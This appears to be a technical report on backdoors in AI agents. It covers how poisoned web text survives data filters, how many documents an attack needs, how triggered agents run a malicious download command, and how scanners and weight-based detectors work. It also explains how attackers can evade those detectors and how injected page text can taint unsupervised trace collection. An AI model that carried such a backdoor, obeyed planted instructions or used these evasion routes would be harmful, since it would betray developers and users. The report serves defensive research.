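$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

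Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 20 times the share for the largest model, yet the backdoor was no stronger. The larger models trained on much more clean text, but this dilution did not protect them. Souly and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The figure of 250 documents is limited evidence about agents, because it is the number needed to install one simple backdoor that produces gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before any further training could weaken the backdoor. In a separate experiment, they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. A backdoor that has to survive later training might therefore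 need more documents.

### From a web comment to a training dataset

Not every document posted online ends up in a training dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment left on a random web page would end up in one. They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages and treated these as the ones an attacker could alter.

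They did not post anything on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in saved copies with their own text, which took the form of short questions and answers. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of these comments. The pages then went through the filters used for Dolma 3. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed the basic rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% passed the checks for English and 47.1% passed the quality check, which leaves about 5.5%. The overall chance is

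$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about $250 / 0.0013 \approx 190{,}000$ pages.

Most of those 190,000 pages would have no comment section. An attacker who posted only on pages that had one would need about $250 / (0.719 \times 0.055) \approx 6{,}300$ comments, which automated tools could easily post. But the estimate assumes that the attacker can post in every comment section. In another count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without accounts. The simulation also left out moderators and server-side spam filters, and other companies may filter their data differently.

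The 0.13% is also hard to apply to the 250 documents because the two studies used different kinds of text. The comments in this study were fluent and averaged 37.5 words. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish, which a moderator or quality filter would be more likely to remove. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, but planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. The figure of 190,000 pages is therefore a rough guide for an attack with fluent text, and neither the comment study nor the one by Souly and colleagues showed that 250 short, fluent comments would install a backdoor.

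Advertisements failed as a route into the training data, although anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before the browser has fetched any advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, mostly just empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in frames that browsers isolate from the rest of the page, so their text was not extracted. A small share of slots contained extractable text, but all of it was automatic topic links or stray code, not text written by advertisers.

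Companies that pretrain models could reduce the risk by removing comments before extracting the text, or by comparing copies of a page from different dates and flagging new comments. A developer choosing between base models can ask whether the publisher does either. Publishers of fully open models are better able to answer, but their openness also lets attackers test text against the same filters. This may not help attackers much. When Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise comments based on the filters' results, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often.

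### From poisoned pretraining to a working agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could still affect an agent after all its later training. They built three models from scratch using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents.

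All later training used clean data. The models went through SFT on about 150,000 examples, including many command-line tasks. They then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the model run a command that downloads a script and executes it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, the backdoor's effect can change long after training.

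Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was an unusual string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Staff at that company could set it off with their own requests, so the attacker would not have to plant anything once the agent was in use. The ordinary trigger worked as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned text.

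The table gives attack success rates after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at least one success in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary, single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare, at least one success in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare, single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

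In the paper's main figures, 92.7% and 10.5%, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produces the malicious command in any of 32 tries. Hu and colleagues justify this by noting that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rates, 50.9% and 1.8%, are closer to what Syros and colleagues measured. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with the 32-try rate for the rare trigger in the largest model ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

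Comparing the two measures shows that some prompts were far more likely than others to set off the backdoor. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance per try, the share with at least one success in 32 tries would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual figure was 10.5%. On most prompts the backdoor never activated, and on the rest it activated in about 17% of tries. An auditor testing a suspected trigger would therefore learn more by trying many different prompts than by repeating a few.

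The higher rate for the ordinary trigger may partly reflect easier prompts. Those prompts were requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is a natural response. The prompts with the rare trigger were other command-line tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The backdoor was still real, since models trained without poison never produced the malicious command on either set of prompts.

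On clean inputs, the poisoned models were hard to tell from unpoisoned ones. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the rare trigger from prompts that had contained it. The researchers did not run a similar check on setup requests that named a different company, so it is unclear how selective the ordinary trigger is.

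The backdoor survived the clean training and became more visible. For the ordinary trigger in the 4B model, the 32-try rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after SFT. The pretrained model had not learned the conversation format used in the test until SFT. DPO and GRPO made little further difference, with rates of 91.3% and 92.7%. For the rare trigger, the rate rose from 0.4% to 13.1% after SFT and ended at 10.5%. A backdoor might therefore barely show in tests of a raw base model, then appear after a developer fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

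These agents were much simpler than commercial ones. They answered each command-line request in a single turn, and the 4B models matched the reference command exactly in only 11.5% of tests. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning on far more than 200 tasks, and how that would affect this kind of backdoor is unknown.

### How many documents an attacker would need

The main experiment's 0.1% share amounts to about 500,000 documents, since 2,500 poisoned documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens in the same 100-billion-token corpus. To plant that many at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try some 380 million random pages, or post about 13 million comments on pages that accept them. Hu and colleagues avoided this obstacle by inserting their documents directly into text that had already been filtered.

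They also tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger in the 4B model, training one model for each amount. The 32-try rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance. With 2,500 documents, the single-try rate was 0.07%, or about 22 malicious commands in 32,000 attempts, so the backdoor had survived but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

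All five runs with 250 documents had a success rate of 0.0% after SFT and at every later stage, so the number that was enough to produce gibberish in the earlier study was not enough to backdoor an agent here. Part of the reason may be that the new documents were shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues. But the run with 2,500 documents had slightly more poisoned text than that study and still had little success. A specific command that has to survive later training seems harder to plant than gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

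It is also unclear whether poisoning a commercial-scale model would take the same number of documents or the same share of the training data, since no model in these experiments had more than 13 billion parameters. At 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token corpus, the size in the estimate cited by NIST, an attacker would need about 55 million documents of this length. If the number stayed constant, as it did for gibberish, 500,000 would be enough.

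### Why stated rules outlasted demonstrations

The results above come from documents that state a rule in ordinary prose, for example in the style of technical documentation that describes what to do when the trigger appears. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrations, invented conversations where a user's message contained the trigger and an assistant replied with the malicious command. Demonstrations did much worse than stated rules, even though they show exactly what the attacker wants. In the 4B model, the final 32-try rate for the ordinary trigger was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with stated rules. For the rare trigger, it was 0.0% with demonstrations and 10.5% with stated rules.

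The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which later training on clean conversations can easily overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something more like a fact. Clean training can teach the agent how to hold a conversation and use a command line without contradicting that fact, so the agent can still use it when choosing an action.

The experiment does not confirm that clean training erased the demonstrations. With the ordinary trigger, their 32-try rate in the 4B model was 0.0% after pretraining, 3.3% after SFT and 3.2% at the end, so it was never high enough to fall much. The model may instead have learned the behaviour only in the conversation formats used in the poisoned text, none of which matched the agent's. Prose would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on a conversation format. Under either explanation, searching the pretraining data for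 suspicious conversations would miss the more effective prose documents.

### Whether larger models are at greater risk

In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, attack success rose with model size for both triggers. Graf and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. With 0.1% poison, fine-tuning reduced the shift towards the favoured company from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest.

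Hu and colleagues counted how often an agent produced a particular command after a trigger, whereas Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to two versions of a sentence, with no trigger involved. Training on ordinary conversations may weaken a general preference because the preference can affect any question about the two companies. It affects a triggered command less directly, since clean data rarely contains the trigger. Larger models could therefore be better both at forgetting planted opinions and at keeping a triggered command.

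Graf and colleagues compared the effect before and after fine-tuning, which shows how much of it survived. Hu and colleagues could not do this reliably because their models had not learned the test's conversation format before SFT. So Hu and colleagues' larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place, preserved it better through later training, or both.

Neither trend is firmly established. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The models therefore differed in training per parameter as well as in size.

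In additional runs, Hu and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers often do, but kept the number of poisoned documents at 50,000. The 32-try rates for the rare trigger were 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model, with one run each. The rates did not rise steadily with size, though single runs are too noisy to rule out such a trend. So a developer has no good reason yet to consider either the small or the large version of a base model safer from poisoned pretraining data.

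## Testing a downloaded model for a hidden trigger

A developer who cannot find out what went into a base model can still examine the model itself. The simplest way is to give it ordinary tasks and watch for harmful actions. Researchers have also built tools that search a model's weights or internal activity for signs of a trigger. Several found most of the backdoors in their creators' own tests, but nearly all of those backdoors were simpler than the ones that threaten agents. Many of the tools also need a second model that the auditor trusts.

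### What ordinary tests can establish

Suppose an auditor gives an agent 100 ordinary tasks, none containing the trigger, and the agent never takes a malicious action. If its true false trigger rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{100}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the false trigger rate is below about 3%. With more tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks.

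This calculation doesn't include the attack success rate, so a clean record doesn't limit how high that rate could be. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 models with a simple backdoor. Of these, 35 never misfired on 57 prompts without the trigger, but each of those 35 misbehaved on at least 80% of prompts with it.

An auditor might still come across the trigger by luck. If it appears on one in every 10,000 pages that an agent reads, 100 tests of one page each have about a 1% chance of including it, and the auditor would need some 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. An attacker can make that number far higher by choosing a rarer phrase. An auditor who already has the right phrase needs very few tests. If the phrase activates the backdoor half the time, five tests have a 97% chance of revealing the backdoor. Much detection research therefore focuses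 on finding the trigger, or something close enough to activate the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches a model for triggers. It needs the model's weights, but no further training or prior knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first extracts text the model has memorised. It gives the model a chat prompt that ends right after the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's message itself. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses each word. Backdoored models often reproduced the examples that had installed the backdoor. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

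Next, the scanner groups similar outputs, finds short pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping pieces into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and treats each sequence as a possible trigger.

It then places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

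Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the parts. A low total is suspicious.

The first part, $L_{\text{attn}}$, concerns attention, which determines how strongly each token affects the processing of later ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens were closely linked to one another but only weakly to the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

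The second part, $L_{\text{ent}}$, is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. A trigger that forces a particular response makes the output much more predictable.

The third part, $L_{\text{div}}$, measures how likely the model is to give its normal answer when the candidate is in the prompt. A real trigger should make that answer much less likely.

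In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors that force a fixed response, it compares the model's answers to 24 simple, unrelated questions and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags a candidate that more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

The search is easier because a candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position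 in the prompt made little difference.

### How well the scanner worked

The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Backdoor | Model | Parameters | Found by the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
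| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed response | Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. For three of the five fixed-response backdoors it missed, it identified part of the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. For the other two, the list of candidates did not include the trigger.

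The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as before. That may be acceptable to a developer checking three possible base models, who can investigate any alarm by hand. But a repository scanning 100,000 clean models would get about 1,000 false alarms even at a rate of 1%.

The test backdoors were also easy to find. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorise it. The trigger came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner has the model begin writing, whereas an agent might encounter its trigger halfway down a long web page. Bullwinkel and colleagues installed their backdoors through SFT, so the results do not show whether the scanner would find one installed through poisoned pretraining text.

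None of the test backdoors involved a tool call either. To catch an agent that sends customers' addresses to an outside server, an auditor would have to give the model simulated tools and write a new score for suspicious calls. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could add scores for other behaviours. They weighted the three parts of the formula differently for the two kinds of backdoor, so an auditor who doesn't know the attacker's aim would have to try several sets of weights.

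Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner cannot examine a model that is available only through an API. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could make the search harder by training a backdoor to ignore near matches to its trigger.

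*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks triggered by a set of short strings spread across a conversation, rather than a single string, and others triggered by fine-tuning the model. A base model with a fine-tuning trigger could pass a scan and begin to misbehave only after the developer had fine-tuned it.

A trigger can also be a topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt to test whether it would reveal the backdoor, as the scanner requires. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have activated it.

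The result casts doubt on the scanner's first step for this kind of trigger but does not measure the scanner's detection rate. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510, and did not run the later steps. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft tests, and those examples had no fixed phrase for the model to memorise. Either the smaller share or the lack of a fixed phrase could explain the result. Attackers who poison an agent's data would probably also control a small share of it.

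### Watch the Weights

An alternative is to run the model and raise an alarm when an input activates something that fine-tuning added. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start by subtracting the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one. For each of two matrices in every layer, they then split the difference into simpler parts by singular value decomposition:

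$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{reference}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

When the layer's input points in direction $v_i$, each part adds to the layer's output in direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the main directions of change. If fine-tuning installed a backdoor, one of them may well correspond to it.

The method keeps the 20 strongest directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer. It then runs ordinary requests through the fine-tuned model and records how closely the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, align with each direction. These measurements set a normal range for each direction. The method flags any later input whose alignment falls outside any of these ranges.

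Zhong and Raghunathan tried nine combinations of training method and trigger, mostly on published models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of the nine, the software flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. The researchers think this happened because the trigger words were common in the calibration requests, so the software had learned to treat them as normal. The software also widens the range it treats as normal after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger might not set one off. These figures therefore apply to the first use of a trigger.

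The method is less useful for choosing a base model because it does not produce the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also used it to audit models before deployment, by reading the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. They ran a million conversations through three well-known open models and found, among other things, that Qwen 2.5 used emojis unusually often. They note that such an audit can reveal a backdoor only if some of the conversations contain its trigger.

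### Why it flagged almost everything on agent tasks

Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights on agents that they had fine-tuned from backdoored base models. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on *τ-bench* and 100% on WebArena. On *τ-bench*, an alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by only $1/0.97$, or about 1.03, which gives the operator almost no information. An alarm on WebArena gives no information, because every task triggers one.

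The researchers blame the calibration data. For *τ-bench*, they calibrated the method on 1,000 clean fine-tuning examples, mostly of general tool use, so the airline tasks in the test looked abnormal. This explanation fits WebArena less well, because its 10,000 calibration traces came from the same imitation websites as the test.

The amount of calibration data may also have mattered. Suppose the software has seen $n-1$ ordinary inputs and receives another of the same kind. For any one direction, the chance that the new input is the highest or lowest of all $n$ is $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

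$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions. With 10,000 calibration inputs the limit is 26%, and with 1,000 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A 1% limit would take 256,000 inputs. Actual rates can be much lower because many directions rise and fall together, as Zhong and Raghunathan's results show. But even this loose limit fails if the agent's work differs from the calibration data, which is likely for an agent that meets new websites every day.

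### When the reference model has the same backdoor

The method also depends on which reference model the auditor subtracts. Let $W_0$ be the weights of a clean original model, $B$ the change that installed a backdoor and $F$ the change from the developer's own clean fine-tuning. The finished agent has weights $W_0 + B + F$. Subtracting the clean original gives

$$\Delta W = (W_0 + B + F) - W_0 = B + F$$

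so the backdoor is part of the difference. Subtracting the backdoored model that the developer downloaded gives

$$\Delta W = (W_0 + B + F) - (W_0 + B) = F$$

and the backdoor has disappeared from the calculation. The trigger might still cause unusual activity along the directions in $F$, but an auditor would have no reason to rely on that.

Boisvert and colleagues say only that the reference was the base model, not whether it was the clean original or the backdoored version. Their perfect catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the method can find an inherited backdoor, especially since the method also flagged nearly everything else.

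Which reference model to use depends on how the backdoor got in. If a malicious publisher has altered a well-known open model, as in the attacks on coding agents by Syros and colleagues, an auditor can download the original and compare the two. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, every released version may contain it, leaving no clean version to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried applying the method directly to a model's weights, without a reference. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

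### Reading the trigger from the weights

The methods so far all run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the weights alone. A model that has learned to react to a certain word should have changed in the early layers that process it. Khilar therefore took every token in the vocabulary, measured how a trusted base model represents it at each of those layers, and calculated how strongly the change in weights acts on that representation. If $x_k$ represents token $k$, the score is

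$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

averaged over several matrices.

The raw scores are of little use, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrected for this with a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the token's score across comparisons of the clean models. A token with a high $z$ is unusual for this particular fine-tuned model.

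On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This is unlikely to happen by chance with vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens, and Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before creating these triggers. The backdoor was simple, though: the model agreed with a user's wrong answer about capital cities whenever a certain phrase was present. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

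The method could catch a careless attacker, but a malicious publisher can read the paper and evade it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, the method recovered none of the triggers, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on clean questions did not change. In another version, Khilar kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised those layers with random noise, again without weakening the attack.

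This method also requires the auditor to have a trusted base model and several clean models fine-tuned from it. A backdoor already in the base model cancels out in the subtraction, so the method misses it.

### Training a second model to match the suspect

The main method in the paper by Haselhorst and colleagues starts with a clean model, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the anchor should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and measure the disagreement, for example with

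$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \cos\!\left(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

where $h_l$ is the model's activations at layer $l$. The score is near zero if they point in the same direction at every layer, and higher if the suspect is computing something that the anchor did not learn.

Prompts related to the trigger can also score highly, so an auditor may learn which subject to investigate without guessing the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. With the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average, even though its prompts did not express an obsession and would not have activated the backdoor.

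Across eight backdoored models, the rankings placed relevant groups much higher than chance would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, they scored from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which they considered realistic for any large collection of prompts. A general collection would be a harder test, particularly if the trigger were a company name or file path that few people mention.

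The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts are related to it. It still gave useful clues about two models in which a memorised string unlocked harmful answers. The highest-ranking groups were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. There might be no such clue for an agent whose backdoor leaks data after an arbitrary string.

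This method was harder to evade than Khilar's. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to stay close to the anchor, its attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the settings. They tried this with only one backdoor, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

The anchor can also be a separately trained model from the same family as the suspect, as it was for the two models with tampered refusals. This could help when the only available ancestor might itself be backdoored, but an anchor from the same family could share a backdoor that came from pretraining. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires a new round of fine-tuning, so checking many base models would take a lot of compute.

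### Searching a model's internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. If one feature corresponded to a trigger, an auditor could monitor that feature or switch it off.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this on Gaperon, a family of English and French models. During training, its developers planted harmless triggers, which are certain words that make an English text continue in French or German. In the model with 8 billion parameters, some features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. But many features that detected the trigger rarely stopped the change of language when switched off or caused it when switched on.

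Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave more control. Removing selected features lowered the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points. Activating one feature caused up to 95% of ordinary English prompts to continue in French. German was much harder to control, perhaps because the training data contained little German.

These experiments relied on knowing the triggers. Antoun and colleagues found the features by comparing triggered prompts with other text, and their best detection came from autoencoders trained on data in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. Zhong and Raghunathan warn that an autoencoder may never learn a feature for a backdoor if its training data doesn't activate that backdoor.

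An auditor of an agent may be able to guess the harmful action, such as sending data to an unfamiliar server. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to a meaningful trigger, such as a particular year. They searched for internal changes that would cause the action, then used autoencoder features to interpret them. The method recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

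### What theory rules out

The failures so far might only mean that the tools are immature. In 2022, however, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some networks an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. In the usual form of such a definition, every efficient test $D$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor must satisfy

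$$\left|\Pr[D(\theta_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\theta_{\text{clean}}) = 1]\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is so small that the test does practically no better than guessing.

As Khilar summarises it, the proof covers two kinds of two-layer network in which the first layer contains random numbers. The attacker instead chooses numbers that look random but hide a secret pattern. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve continuous learning with errors, the problem of recognising a hidden repeating pattern in noisy data. For the other, it assumes the same about sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint direction that depends on only a few of many variables.

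If those assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of network. A tool also couldn't reliably recover these backdoors' triggers, because an auditor could use a recovered trigger to demonstrate that the backdoor exists. Khilar also cites later work that extends undetectability to pretrained image models, and a proof that backdoors in one class of deeper networks can be undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power.

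The proofs do not show that the backdoors in current agents are undetectable, because they do not cover the language models that agents use and they assume an attacker who sets the weights directly. A malicious publisher could in principle do that, but someone who plants instructions on a web page or adds traces to a dataset cannot, because the developer's training process determines the weights. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this difference helps the defender. To acquire a backdoor from poisoned examples, a model must be able to learn from them to recognise the trigger, and Kaneko argues that an auditor with the weights could then reconstruct what it learned. Even if the argument is correct, a practical tool for doing this in a large agent may be a long way off.

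An undetectable backdoor may still be stoppable. The theorem concerns whether a test can tell two sets of weights apart, so it does not weaken defenses that need no detection, such as blocking connections to unfamiliar servers.

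## Collecting traces on pages that other people control

After choosing a base model, a developer collects traces for fine-tuning. Many web-agent projects have a teacher model browse websites without human supervision, so anyone who can put text on those sites can influence the training data. In experiments, this influence produced student models that nearly always followed the attacker's instructions. The real web looks less dangerous for now, because few pages contain instructions designed to steal data, and commercial models from 2026 resist most injections in their makers' tests. But the published pipelines used older teachers and filtered traces for task progress, not safety.

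### How an unsupervised pipeline works

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collects traces by having a model explore a site first, then labelling the session with the task it amounted to. In the more obvious method, one model invents tasks and another attempts them, but some of those tasks turn out to be impossible on the site.

Llama-3.1-70B does every job, with a different prompt for each. As the explorer, it receives an invented user persona and takes up to 40 actions on a site. After each action, a summariser describes how the page changed. After every four actions, a labeller reads the summaries so far and writes an instruction that would explain them, such as "find a desk lamp under $30". A scorer then gives the session a 1 if the changes match the instruction and a 0 if they do not. If the score is 1, the software saves the trace so far and the explorer continues; otherwise,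 the session ends.

The explorer acted before the instruction was written, so some of its actions may be poor ways to carry it out. The model therefore goes back through the saved pages and chooses a new action for each one, with the instruction in its prompt. It also attempts the instruction twice from scratch, and the scorer picks the best of the three traces.

Murty and colleagues collected more than 10,000 traces this way from 20 websites. Five were WebArena's imitation sites, and 15 were live sites, including Amazon, GitHub and BBC News. Fine-tuning on the imitation-site traces raised an eight-billion-parameter student's success on WebArena from 1.0% to 16.3%. Fine-tuning on the live traces raised its success on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites, from 4.4% to 35.2%, compared with 28.1% for a student trained only on the imitation sites. Developers therefore have a practical reason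 to collect traces on the live web.

### Where a page's text can act

Text on a page can affect this pipeline in more than one place. Murty and colleagues did not test injections, but their design shows which parts read the page directly.

| Part of the pipeline | What it reads | What hidden instructions could do |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | The page, the persona and its earlier actions | Cause a harmful action |
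| Summariser | The page before and after each action, and the action | Cause a misleading summary |
| Labeller | The summaries | Influence the goal, if the summaries repeat the instructions |
| Scorer | The goal and the summaries | Influence the score, in the same indirect way |
| Choice of new actions | The goal, the page and the earlier actions | Cause a harmful action in the final training example |

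The step in the last row gives an attacker a second chance, because the model reads the same page again when it chooses the new action and may follow hidden instructions that the explorer ignored. By then the scorer has approved the session based on the effects of the explorer's original actions, so it has not judged the effects of their replacements.

On live sites, Murty and colleagues prohibited logins and content submissions, ran at most ten agents at once and made each one wait half a second between actions. These rules mainly protect websites from the agents. The researchers describe no check for pages that try to manipulate the agents.

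### Why a harmful step can still score well

The labeller and scorer work from the summaries alone. If $\delta$ is the list of summaries, the goal $\hat{g}$ and the score $s$ are

$$\hat{g} = L(\delta), \qquad s(\hat{g}, \delta) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Neither the labeller nor the scorer takes the actions or the pages as input. Suppose an explorer searches a shop for lamps, opens a product page, sends the user's details to an outside server because of hidden text on that page, and then adds the lamp to the basket. The summaries might mention search results, a product page and a basket with one lamp. Sending the data changed nothing on the screen, so its summary might just describe an unchanged page. The labeller would write a goal about buying a lamp, and the scorer would find that the changes matched it.

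A more thorough summary might not help. If it mentioned that the agent had registered with an outside service, the labeller could include the registration in the goal. The harmful action would then look like something the user had requested.

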